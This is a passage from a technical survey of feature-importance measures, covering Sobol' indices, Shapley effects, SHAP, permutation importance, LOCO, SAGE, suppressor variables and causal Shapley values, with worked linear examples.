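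Grömping recommends LMG for a rough assessment when there is no good theory of the subject, and PMVD or a non-negative Pratt measure for analysts who care about what each regressor adds to the others. She also warns against using any of these measures to predict the effect of an intervention. Changing one regressor may alter its correlations with the others, and then the old shares no longer apply.

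### Sobol' indices and Shapley effects

None of this requires a linear model if v(S) is the variance of the conditional expectation, Var(E[f(X) | X_S]). This is the variance of the best possible predictions of f from the features in S. Engineers who study computer simulations use two quantities based on it, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol':

first-order index of x_j = Var(E[f | x_j]) / Var(f)

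total index of x_j = E[Var(f | all other features)] / Var(f)

The first-order index is the share of variance that x_j explains alone. The total index is the share that remains, on average, when all the other features are known, which is the share x_j adds when it enters last. The *Shapley effect* is the Shapley value of the same v(S), divided by Var(f). Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) introduced the term in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*.

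Owen proved in 2014 that the Shapley effect lies between the two indices when the inputs are independent. The terms of the functional ANOVA are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up to Var(f). The first-order index counts only the variance of x_j's main effect. The total index adds the full variance of every interaction that involves x_j, and the Shapley effect adds an equal share of each. Since variances cannot be negative,

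first-order index ≤ Shapley effect ≤ total index

In the model x1 + x1·x2, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the main effect of x1 and the interaction each have a variance of 1, and x2 has no main effect.

| Model | Feature | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1·x2, independent | x1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| | x2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
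| 3·x1 + x2, correlation 0.5 | x1 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| | x2 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

In the linear example, the first-order indices are larger than the total ones, which reverses the inequality that holds for independent features. The first-order index of x1 includes the variation in x2 that x1 predicts, while its total index counts only the variation in x1 that x2 cannot predict. The gap between the indices comes entirely from correlation, since the model has no product terms, whereas with independent features it would measure interactions.

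With two inputs, the Shapley effect is always the midpoint of the two indices, whatever the model. With three, it can fall outside them. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) shows this with the model x1 + x2·x3, where all three inputs are normal with mean 0. Let each input have variance 1, let x1 and x3 have a correlation of about 0.71, and let x2 be independent of both. The variance of the model is then 2. Input x3 explains 0.5 of this variance on its own and adds 0.5 when the other two inputs are already known, so both of its indices are 0.25. But it adds 1.5 when only x2 is known, because it then both helps predict x1 and determines x2·x3. This raises its Shapley effect to 0.29.

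Shapley effects have two advantages over the indices when features are correlated. They are never negative, and they always add up to 1. They also stay the same under any reversible re-encoding of a feature, such as taking logarithms. If two features determine each other exactly, they receive equal effects, even when one has a coefficient a million times larger. As with LMG, a feature the model doesn't use can receive credit. If a model returns x1 and ignores x2, and the two have correlation ρ, the Shapley effect of x2 is ρ²/2.

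The separate indices, however, are easier to connect to a decision. In the linear example, an engineer who could measure only one input exactly would remove 94% of the uncertainty in the output, on average, by measuring x1. If x2 were already known, measuring x1 would remove the remaining 52%. The Shapley effect of 73% is the average of these two figures, so it doesn't give the reduction in either situation. It also takes a lot of computation, though Song and colleagues reduce the amount with random sampling.

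### The mean absolute SHAP value

Averaging absolute SHAP values over many cases also gives one number per feature. In the linear example, marginal removal gives 2.39 and 0.80, or about 0.8 times each coefficient. These numbers measure how far each feature typically moves the prediction from the average prediction, in the prediction's units, such as euros. The variance shares are in squared units, which is one reason the ratio between the features is 3 to 1 for these averages and 9 to 1 for the squared coefficients.

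Mean absolute scores do not divide up any total. In the linear example they sum to 3.19, but the prediction's average absolute distance from its mean is 2.88, because contributions of opposite sign partly cancel. The two scores, 2.39 and 0.80, come from marginal removal and would be the same for any correlation between the features. Conditional removal gives 2.35 and 1.31 here.

Mean absolute SHAP values and variance-based measures can rank features differently even when the features are independent and the model is linear. Suppose a rare allergy, present in 1% of patients, raises a predicted risk score by 10 points, and a common gene variant, present in half, raises it by 1 point. The mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.2 for the allergy and 0.5 for the variant, so the variant ranks first. The variance of the SHAP values is 0.99 for the allergy and 0.25 for the variant, so the allergy ranks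 first, because squaring gives more weight to rare but large effects.

One can recover variance shares from SHAP scores by multiplying each score by the prediction's deviation from its mean and averaging over the population, which gives the score's covariance with the prediction. The scores for each case add up to that deviation, so the covariances add up to Var(f). Under conditional removal they equal the Shapley effects before division by Var(f), because the covariance of E[f | X_S] with f is the variance of E[f | X_S]. In the linear example, the conditional score of x1 is 3.25·x1 − 0.75·x2, and its covariance with the prediction is 3.25·3.5 − 0.75·2.5 = 9.5, the LMG share. The marginal score, 3·x1, has a covariance of 10.5 with the prediction, which is Pratt's measure.

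## Importance measured by loss of accuracy

Dividing R² among the features requires fitting a regression on every subset of them. A simpler approach is to remove one feature and measure how much worse the predictions become. A loss function L(y, p) sets the penalty for predicting p when the true outcome is y. For numerical outcomes it is usually the squared error, (y − p)². For class probabilities it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true class.

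### Four definitions

In these formulas, E is the average over the population, X_j is the feature being scored, and X_rest contains all the other features.

- Permutation importance is E[L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_rest))] − E[L(Y, f(X))], where X̃_j is a random draw from the overall distribution of x_j, independent of Y and of the other features.
- Conditional permutation importance uses the same formula, but X̃_j is a draw from the distribution of x_j among cases with the same X_rest, made without looking at Y.
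- LOCO is E[L(Y, f_−j(X_rest))] − E[L(Y, f(X))], where f_−j is a new model that the same learning algorithm produces without x_j.
- SAGE is the Shapley value of v(S) = E[L(Y, f_∅)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))], where f_S is the average prediction given the features in S, and f_∅ is the overall average prediction.

Permutation importance needs only the model's predictions, but it evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. Conditional permutation avoids this if the analyst knows how x_j depends on the other features, which usually requires a second model. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package with several such models, some of which handle categorical as well as continuous features.

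LOCO needs no artificial inputs, but it requires retraining the model for each feature. Its result depends on the learning algorithm as well as the fitted model. Burk and colleagues therefore distinguish between a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm across many training samples, and to the best possible predictor.

SAGE as defined requires conditional averages for every set of features. In practice, Covert and colleagues sample random orders and use marginal removal. They note that marginal removal makes the scores reflect less of the information each feature carries and more of how the model works. A feature's SAGE score is also the average, over all cases, of its SHAP values computed for the loss instead of the prediction.

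### The scores in a correct linear model

Suppose Y is a linear function of the features plus independent noise, and f has the true coefficients. With squared error, the first three scores have simple formulas.

Replacing x_j with X̃_j adds β_j·(X_j − X̃_j) to the prediction error. The noise is independent of this term, so the expected squared error rises by β_j²·E[(X_j − X̃_j)²]. In permutation importance, X_j and X̃_j are independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the variance of X_j. In the conditional version, they are independent draws among cases with the same X_rest, so the conditional variance replaces the overall variance.

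For LOCO, the best model without x_j replaces x_j with its expected value given the other features. The extra error is β_j·(X_j − E[X_j | X_rest]), whose mean square is β_j² times the conditional variance of X_j. There is no factor of 2 because an expected value, unlike a random draw, adds no variation of its own.

| Measure | Formula | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2·β_j²·Var(x_j) | 18 | 2 |
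| Conditional permutation | 2·β_j²·E[Var(x_j given the rest)] | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| LOCO | β_j²·E[Var(x_j given the rest)] | 6.75 | 0.75 |
| SAGE, conditional removal | Shapley value | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| SAGE, marginal removal | Shapley value | 10.5 | 2.5 |

The last two columns are for the linear example, where the conditional variance of each feature is 0.75. The two SAGE rows match earlier results. With conditional removal, v(S) is the variance that the features in S explain, so SAGE equals LMG. With marginal removal, v({1}) = 12 and v({2}) = 4, and SAGE equals Pratt's measure. Because Pratt's measure can be negative, marginal SAGE can be too, even for a correct model.

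The first three measures all give a ratio of nine to one here, because correlation reduces the conditional variance of both features equally. With more features, the rankings can differ. Suppose a third feature, independent of the other two, has variance 1 and a coefficient of 2.8. Its permutation importance is 15.68, below the 18 for x1, but its LOCO is 7.84, above the 6.75 for x1.

*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) extends the permutation formula to regression functions that are sums of one-feature curves, showing that a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its own curve. No comparably simple formula is known for functions that are not such sums. If the function is x1·x2 and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, each feature's importance includes the whole interaction. Shuffling either one raises the expected squared error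 by 2, although the variance of the product is only 1.

### LOCO, R² and the t-statistic

In regression, LOCO is the variance a feature adds when it is included last, as described in the previous section. This equals the variance of Y times the drop in R² when the feature is left out. If Y has variance 26 in the linear example, leaving out x1 lowers R² from 0.50 to 0.24, and LOCO is 26 times the unrounded drop, or 6.75. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that this relationship holds for any regression function, linear or not, if the models with and without the feature are both the best possible ones. In that case, dividing LOCO by the variance of the predictions gives the total Sobol' index. For x1, this is 6.75/13, or 0.52, as in the previous section.

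In least squares, the sample version of LOCO is proportional to the squared t-statistic. Let δ_ij be the part of x_j in case i that a regression on the other features does not predict. As Hooker and Mentch show, dropping x_j raises the sum of squared errors by β̂_j²·Σδ_ij², where β̂_j is the estimated coefficient. The squared standard error of β̂_j is s²/Σδ_ij², where s² is the estimated noise variance. Therefore

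t_j² = β̂_j²·Σδ_ij² / s² = (rise in the sum of squared errors) / s²

For a sample of n cases, LOCO is the rise in squared error per case, s²·t_j²/n. Because s² and n are the same for every feature, LOCO and the absolute t-statistic rank features identically. They respond differently to sample size because the t-statistic measures the strength of the evidence that a coefficient is not zero, while LOCO measures how much accuracy depends on the feature. In the linear example, with noise variance 13, increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 cases raises the t-statistics from about 7.2 and 2.4 to about 72 and 24, but LOCO stays near 6.75 and 0.75.

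Permutation importance has no such link to a test. It equals the squared standardised coefficient times 2·Var(Y), and it does not depend on how well the other features could replace the permuted feature. As the correlation in the linear example approaches 1, permutation importance stays at 18 and 2 for the two features, but LOCO approaches zero for both.

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) derives the same contrast on a square-root scale, where permutation importance follows the coefficient and LOCO follows the t-statistic. The derivation assumes that all pairs of features are equally correlated and relies on a conjecture about how much of a removed feature's coefficient each remaining feature absorbs. Standard least-squares theory proves the conjecture, because the conjectured amount is the coefficient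 from an ordinary regression of the removed feature on the others.

### Flexible models and correlated features

In their simulations, Bladen and colleagues found near-perfect agreement with the formulas for linear regression. Random forests followed the same trends less closely, partly because a tree splits on one feature at a time. Suppose Y is 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + 2·x4 plus noise, and x1 and x2 are almost identical. When a tree splits on either of these two, it captures the effect of both, as if that feature had a coefficient of 4. Trees therefore tend to split on them early, which inflates their importance. When two positively correlated features have coefficients with opposite signs, their importance is understated instead.

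Permutation importance can also give false positives in ordinary linear regression. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that if an irrelevant feature is correlated with others, its score does not go to zero as the test set grows. When two features are strongly correlated in the training data, the fitted regression may make one coefficient too large and the other too small, because the two errors nearly cancel on real cases. Shuffling one of the features stops the errors from cancelling, so accuracy falls, and a larger test set only makes the estimate of that loss more precise.

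Hooker and Mentch compared the alternatives in their simulation with known coefficients. Conditional permutation, dropping the feature and retraining, and shuffling the feature and retraining all ranked the features in about the same order for linear models, random forests and neural networks. All three gave the two correlated features less importance as the correlation rose.

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) compares two shortcuts on simulated data with 5,000 cases, where the correct LOCO score is β1²·(1 − ρ²) times the feature's variance. Dropping the feature from the existing model without retraining increasingly overestimated the score as the correlation ρ rose, for both neural networks and boosted trees. Dropping the feature and then briefly training the existing model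 further remained accurate.

### Four cases

Verdinelli and Wasserman use four cases to show how correlation affects LOCO and the Shapley value of explained variance. The model has d features with variance 1. The first has coefficient β, and the others have coefficient γ.

| Case | Coefficients | Features | LOCO of x1 | Shapley value of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Independent | β² | β² |
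| 2 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Identical | 0 | γ²·(d − 1)²/d |

In case 2, x1 is the only feature in the formula, yet its LOCO is zero because any of its copies can replace it. Its Shapley value is also close to zero if there are many copies. In case 4, x1 has a coefficient of zero but can receive a large Shapley value. With ten identical features and γ = 1, the variance of the predictions, γ²·(d − 1)², is 81, and the features share it equally, so x1 receives 8.1. If all the features were independent, each of the others would receive 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman give x1's value in case 4 as γ²d², which would be 100, more than the entire variance of the predictions.

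Verdinelli and Wasserman call both results misleading and use the term "correlation distortion". This judgement assumes that the coefficients have a meaning beyond their role in prediction, for example because they describe a physical mechanism. When features are identical, the data don't determine the coefficients, so Verdinelli and Wasserman would rather say that the importance of x1 cannot be estimated than report a small number. They accept that this is a matter of opinion.

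### The case against Shapley values

Verdinelli and Wasserman also doubt that Shapley's axioms suit feature importance. The axioms refer to every set of features, but most sets give poor models, and Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to care how a measure behaves on those. They also see no reason why importance should add up to a total, especially when features interact. A LOCO of 7.2 means that the expected loss rises by 7.2 without the feature, whereas a Shapley value of 7.2 is an average over many models that nobody intends to use. Finally, estimating a Shapley value accurately requires training a number of sampled models proportional to the number of cases, which can be thousands.

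They recommend a normalised LOCO, which divides the score by the variance of x_j that the other features leave unexplained:

normalised LOCO = E[(μ(X) − μ_−j(X_rest))²] / E[(X_j − E[X_j | X_rest])²]

Here μ is the average outcome given all features, and μ_−j is the average outcome given all except x_j. For a linear model the result is β_j², so the linear example gives 6.75/0.75 = 9 and 0.75/0.75 = 1. If the other features determine x_j completely, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Unlike plain LOCO, the normalised version depends on the feature's units, as a coefficient does.

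For nonlinear models, correlation can still affect the normalised score. Verdinelli and Wasserman also consider a "decorrelated" LOCO, the value that LOCO would have if x_j were independent of the other features. It removes the effect of correlation but needs predictions for combinations of feature values with little or no data, so they call correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain". In one simulation, another feature was almost exactly three times the square of the feature of interest, and the decorrelated score was far too small.

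Estimating the normalised LOCO also requires care. With 21 correlated features and a true coefficient of 5, standard random forests underestimated it, and the error grew with the correlation. Fitting a linear regression first and training the forest on its residuals largely removed the error.

### The case for shared credit

Others consider it a fault that LOCO gives zero to two features that duplicate each other. In *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, Williamson and Feng argue that if each of two collinear features predicts the outcome on its own, both should receive the same positive score. Their examples concern decisions about what to measure, such as which patient data a hospital should collect. If two blood tests give the same information, LOCO scores both zero, and a hospital that dropped both would lose that information.

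Iooss and Prieur make a related point about simplifying computer simulations, where an engineer may want to know which inputs can be held constant without changing the output much. They argue that an input can be held constant if its Shapley effect is near zero, because that rules out any significant contribution through interactions or correlation. A total Sobol' index of zero is not enough, since the input may still be correlated with one that matters.

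Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that Shapley values share credit among correlated features but doubt that this solves the problem. Case 2 supports their doubt. A hundred copies of an essential feature would each receive only 1% of the credit, so someone who discarded every feature with a small score would discard all of them. Sharing credit protects against this mistake only when there are few copies.

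Leaving out correlated features as a group addresses the problem more directly. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.99, removing either feature alone raises the prediction error by at most 0.18, but removing both raises it by 15.94. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding the features most correlated with it one at a time, and plotting how LOCO grows. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of features together, because no score for a single feature measures their joint importance.

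### Two kinds of association

According to Ewald and colleagues, the choice of method depends on which association in the data the analyst wants to detect. A feature is unconditionally associated with Y if knowing it alone helps to predict Y. It is conditionally associated if knowing it helps to predict Y when all the other features are already known.

Neither conditional nor unconditional association implies the other. Suppose we toss two fair coins, and Y is 1 if exactly one lands heads. Each coin alone is useless for predicting Y, but together they determine it, so each is associated with Y only conditional on the other. The ignored barometer from the first section, by contrast, is associated with rain only unconditionally.

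The table lists what a non-zero score implies. A model is optimal here if it has the lowest possible expected squared error or cross-entropy.

| Non-zero score | Implied association with Y | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Unconditional | Among cases with the same Y, the feature is independent of the others |
| Gain in accuracy from the feature alone | Unconditional | Optimal models |
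| Conditional permutation importance | Conditional on all other features | Draws from the correct conditional distribution |
| LOCO | Conditional on all other features | Optimal models |
| SAGE, conditional removal | Conditional on at least one set of other features, possibly the empty set | Optimal model |

The condition for permutation importance rarely holds. Ewald and colleagues give the example of the model f = x1 − x2, where x2 always equals x1 and Y is independent of both. All variables have mean 0 and variance 1. The model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction, and its expected squared error is 1. After x1 is shuffled, the error is Y − X̃1 + x2, whose three terms are independent, so its variance is 3. Permutation importance is therefore 2, although x1 contains no information about Y. Independent features are not enough either. In the coin example, shuffling one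 coin ruins the predictions of a perfect model, although that coin alone is unrelated to Y.

A score of zero is weaker evidence than a non-zero one. If a feature affects the spread of the outcome but not its average, the best model under squared error ignores the feature, and every method in the table gives it zero. With cross-entropy and an optimal model, a score of zero does imply no association of the kind in question, although permutation importance needs further independence conditions.

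Ewald and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with five features. x1 and x2 were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome. x3 and x4 were also near-copies of each other, and the outcome was x4 + x5 + x4·x5 plus a little noise. They fitted a linear model with pairwise products to 7,000 cases, and it had an R² above 0.99 on new data. But the model contained the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, which is close to zero unless one of the two features is permuted. Both therefore appeared relevant under permutation importance, while x3 did not, although it predicts the outcome well on its own. Training models on one feature at a time correctly identified x3, x4 and x5.

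Conditional permutation and LOCO singled out x5, which Ewald and colleagues count as the only conditionally associated feature. Strictly, x4 is conditionally associated too, because the outcome depends on it directly. But x3 predicts x4 so well that x4's LOCO score is only about a hundredth of x5's and would be hard to distinguish from zero on a plot.

### Bicycle rentals

The same distinction explains why permutation importance and LOCO ranked the features of one random forest differently in the opening bicycle-rental example. According to Ewald and colleagues, features with a non-zero LOCO help to predict daily rentals even when all the other features are known. This assumes that the forest is close to optimal, which its high R² does not guarantee. A high permutation importance does not even show that a feature is associated with rentals.

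Hooker and Mentch found a sharper disagreement in hourly rental data with 14 features. Temperature ranked high on a random forest's standard permutation importance, but low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. A likely reason is that season, month and hour carry much of the same information. They warn that an analyst who selected features by the standard scores might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have made later models worse.

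## What a score says about the data and about causes

A high score for a feature does not prove that the feature is related to the outcome or that changing it would change the outcome, though readers often conclude both. Either conclusion can be wrong even when the model predicts perfectly and the score is exact.

### Suppressor variables

Suppose s is the severity of a disease, and a blood test measures s plus a harmless baseline n that varies from person to person. The model receives the test result, x1 = s + n, and a separate measurement of the baseline, x2 = n. Let s and n be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model x1 − x2 then predicts s exactly.

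x2 alone cannot help predict s, because the two are independent. But without x2, the best prediction is x1/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Statisticians use the term "suppressor variable" for a feature like x2, which is unrelated to the outcome but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may need the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

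| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, marginal removal | x1 | −x2 |
| SHAP, conditional removal | 0.75·x1 − 0.5·x2 | 0.25·x1 − 0.5·x2 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.5 |
| LMG | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Pratt's measure | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance with the prediction | 1 | 0 |

Only the last two measures give x2 a score of zero. Pratt's measure does so because x2 has no covariance with the outcome.

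Ordinary regression has the same property, so the comparison with regression holds here. If the outcome also contained noise of variance 1, a regression on 100 cases would typically give x2 a coefficient near −1 and a t-statistic of about −7, although a plot of the outcome against x2 would show no trend. The coefficient is correct, because among patients with the same test result, those with a higher baseline are less ill. Simpler models don't avoid this difficulty. Haufe and colleagues point out that generalised additive models share it, and that a model with few non-zero coefficients may still include a suppressor.

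The example also shows that it can be unclear what "using" a feature means. If a patient's baseline rises by one unit, x1 and x2 both rise by one unit and the prediction stays the same. The prediction falls by 1 only if someone raises the entry for x2 by one unit without changing x1. In real cases, the prediction is statistically independent of x2, even though x2 appears in the formula. Haufe and colleagues point out that in an audit, a high score for a protected attribute such as sex may mean either that the model discriminates or that it removes the effect of sex from another feature.

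### The covariance pattern

A 2014 paper on brain imaging, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed a remedy for linear models. Its first author was Stefan Haufe. The coefficients describe how to extract a signal from the features, but researchers who map brain activity usually want to know where the signal appears. The paper therefore replaces each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the prediction:

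pattern of x_j = Cov(x_j, f(x)) = Σ_k Cov(x_j, x_k)·β_k

In the blood-test example, x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The pattern is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1 for x1 and 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0 for x2.

For the linear example, 3·x1 + x2 with correlation 0.5, the pattern is 3.5 for x1 and 2.5 for x2. Because both features have variance 1, these are the slopes from regressing the outcome on each feature alone. Scoring features one at a time has two drawbacks. A feature the model doesn't use can still get a score, as x2 would get 1.5 for the model 3·x1. Features that matter only in combination can also score zero, as both coins would in the earlier example where the outcome is 1 if exactly one lands heads.

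### Theory and benchmarks

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores of many methods for a similar problem. The outcome is one of two classes, and only x1 carries information about the class. The noise in x1 and x2 has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The best linear classifier gives x2 a weight of −c·s1/s2 times the weight of x1. Whenever c is not zero, the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, both versions of SHAP, permutation importance and partial dependence plots give x2 a non-zero score. The covariance pattern gives it a score of zero, as do M plots, which average the prediction over cases with the same value of x2.

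Wilming and colleagues also report that a Shapley value based on R² gives a suppressor a score of zero. Their calculation keeps the coefficients of the full model, so the result is Pratt's measure. LMG gives a suppressor a positive share, as the table shows.

Looking only at the largest scores does not solve the problem, because x2's weight can be more than twice x1's. Standardising the coefficients would put x1 first again in this two-feature case, but x2's coefficient would still not be zero.

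*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) presented an earlier benchmark, which tested the methods on artificial images. The benchmark counts a feature as important only if it is statistically dependent on the outcome. Wilming and Haufe's group later called the corresponding requirement, that a non-zero score must imply such a dependence, the *statistical association property*.

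The benchmark has 100 data sets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covers the whole image. The upper right corner is therefore useful only for removing the distractor from the upper left. Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 800 images per data set and measured how well each method separated class-related pixels from the others. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random class-related pixel receives a larger absolute score than a random unrelated pixel, so 0.5 is chance level.

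At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but LIME and permutation importance had a median AUROC of only about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. The covariance pattern came close to a perfect score, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which apply the same idea inside a neural network. Permutation importance and relevance propagation gave the upper right corner, which has only the distractor, much higher scores than the lower left corner, which has only the signal.

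The pattern did well partly because the class-related pixels in these images are exactly those with a non-zero covariance with the class, which is what the pattern estimates. The benchmark shows that the other methods measure something else, but it can't show which definition of importance is right. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole data set, so they explained little about the individual image. Wilming and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors in real applications is hard to estimate and may vary widely between fields.

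*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) later extended the approach to nonlinear problems. It introduced PatternLocal, which converts the coefficients of a local linear surrogate, for example from LIME or KernelSHAP, into a pattern. PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of nonlinear image problems. Other test datasets include texts balanced by gender and brain scans with artificial lesions.

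Haufe and colleagues want developers to start from what users need to know, turn that into a formal requirement, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. They regard the statistical association property as necessary but not sufficient for most purposes. They also object to testing explanations by removing highly scored features and checking whether accuracy falls, because removing a suppressor reduces accuracy and its high score would therefore pass the test.

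### Whether a suppressor should score zero

Someone who wants to know which features are needed for accurate predictions has good reason to reject a score of zero for x2. If a clinic stopped measuring the baseline because of that score, the mean squared error of its predictions would rise from 0 to 0.5. The non-zero LOCO score also reflects a real relation in the data, since x2 and the outcome are associated among patients with the same x1. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who may ask which biomarkers are associated with a disease and whether measuring a particular one is necessary for the best predictions. On its own, x2 is not associated with the outcome, but measuring it is necessary for the best predictions.

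Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the model can be useful, for example when debugging. But they object that people given an "explanation" assume the feature is related to the outcome. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that age is a risk factor, or may distrust a good model because age is known to be irrelevant. They suggest reporting only features that both influence the model and are associated with the outcome. In the blood-test example, that list would contain only x1 and would hide why the model works so well. Reporting the two properties separately would keep that information by showing that x2 has a LOCO score of 0.5 but no association with the outcome on its own.

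### Confounders, mediators and the Table 2 fallacy

A feature can be associated with the outcome without affecting it. In the blood-test example, x1 is strongly associated with severity, but the disease affects the test result and not the other way round. Lowering the test result without treating the disease would change the prediction but leave the patient just as ill. Wilming and colleagues make a similar point about counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that changes the decision. In this example, the smallest change that lowers a prediction from 1 to 0 is to reduce x1 by 0.5 and raise x2 by 0.5, neither of which affects the disease.

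A score can mix different causal relations, even for features that precede the outcome. A *confounder* causes both a feature and the outcome. A *mediator* is a variable through which a feature affects the outcome.

A chain of three variables shows the difference. Suppose training (x1) improves a runner's fitness (x2), and fitness improves speed (Y):

x2 = 0.5·x1 + noise

Y = 2·x2

In this example, one more unit of training raises fitness by 0.5 and speed by 1, so the total effect of training on speed is 1. Its direct effect, with fitness held fixed, is 0. A regression of speed on both features returns the direct effect, with coefficients of 0 for training and 2 for fitness. Marginal SHAP therefore gives training a score of zero for every runner, although training is the only way to become faster.

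Now suppose training also improves technique, so that speed follows the linear example, Y = 3·x1 + x2 plus noise, where x1 is training and x2 is fitness. Fitness still rises by 0.5 per unit of training. The coefficient 3 is the direct effect of training, and the total effect of training is 3 + 0.5·1 = 3.5. The coefficient 1 is the total effect of fitness, because no other variable lies between fitness and speed. Training affects both fitness and speed, so it confounds the effect of fitness on speed, and including training in the regression removes this confounding.

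The coefficients 3 and 1 thus measure different kinds of effect, although they come from the same regression. Reading every coefficient in a regression as the same kind of effect is called the Table 2 fallacy. The epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named it in 2013 after the table in which medical papers often list these coefficients. To estimate both total effects here, an analyst needs one regression on training alone, which gives a slope of 3.5, and another on both features for the effect of fitness.

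Readers can make the same mistake with a chart of SHAP values. With marginal removal, a runner at (1, −1) has a contribution of 3 from training and −1 from fitness. The training contribution leaves out the effect that training has through fitness, while the fitness contribution includes the whole effect of fitness. If nobody had recorded training, a model based on fitness alone would have a slope of 2.5. An attribution method would report that slope correctly but would not show that 1.5 of it comes from training, the missing confounder.

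### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Two variants of the Shapley value use knowledge about which features cause which. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) adds known causes before their effects, which drops the symmetry axiom but keeps the other three. Its value function uses conditional removal.

*Causal Shapley Values* still averages over all feature orders but changes the value function. v(S) becomes the average prediction after an intervention sets the features in S to their values in the input being explained and the other features change accordingly. Setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes.

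In the linear example, suppose x1 causes x2. Setting x1 to 1 raises the average of x2 to 0.5, so v({1}) = 3.5. Setting x2 to −1 leaves the average of x1 at 0, so v({2}) = −1. x1 contributes 3.5 when it comes first and 2 − (−1) = 3 when it comes second, so its causal Shapley value is the average, 3.25. This is the sum of a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect through x2 of 0.25, which is the average of 0.5 when x1 comes first and 0 when x2 is already set.

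| Reason for the correlation | Total effects per unit | Causal Shapley values at (1, −1) | Asymmetric Shapley values at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 3.5 and 1 | 3.25 and −1.25 | 3.5 and −1.5 |
| x2 causes x1 | 3 and 2.5 | 3.75 and −1.75 | 4.5 and −2.5 |
| A hidden common cause | 3 and 1 | 3 and −1 | 4 and −2 |

The joint distribution of features and predictions is the same in all three rows, and so are the regression coefficients. In the last row, neither feature influences the other, so the asymmetric method has no causal order to apply. It returns the ordinary conditional scores, which wrongly credit each feature with an influence on the other.

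Neither variant gives the total effect of every feature. In the first row, the asymmetric score of x1 equals its total effect of 3.5, but x2's score of −1.5 is relative to the x2 value of 0.5 expected from x1. The causal score of x1 is less than 3.5 because half the orders set x2 first, which blocks the indirect path. Both variants divide the prediction among the features, and total effects usually do not add up to the prediction.

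*Causal Shapley Values* illustrates the choice with bicycle rentals on two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3. Both days had a temperature of about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to season, as the root cause, while causal Shapley values gave credit to both season and temperature.

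Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. To compute asymmetric Shapley values, they placed age, sex, native country and race before all other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Much of the information about income that sex provides in these data is also present in later features such as occupation and working hours, and ordinary Shapley values attribute it to those features instead.

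Asymmetric scores depend heavily on the assumed order. For the two coins, when exactly one lands heads, each coin has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst assumes that the first coin precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even if the first doesn't influence the second. Causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

### When the outcome causes a feature

Both variants were designed to explain predictions, so a causal order among the features does not guarantee a correct statement about the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test:

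glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + noise

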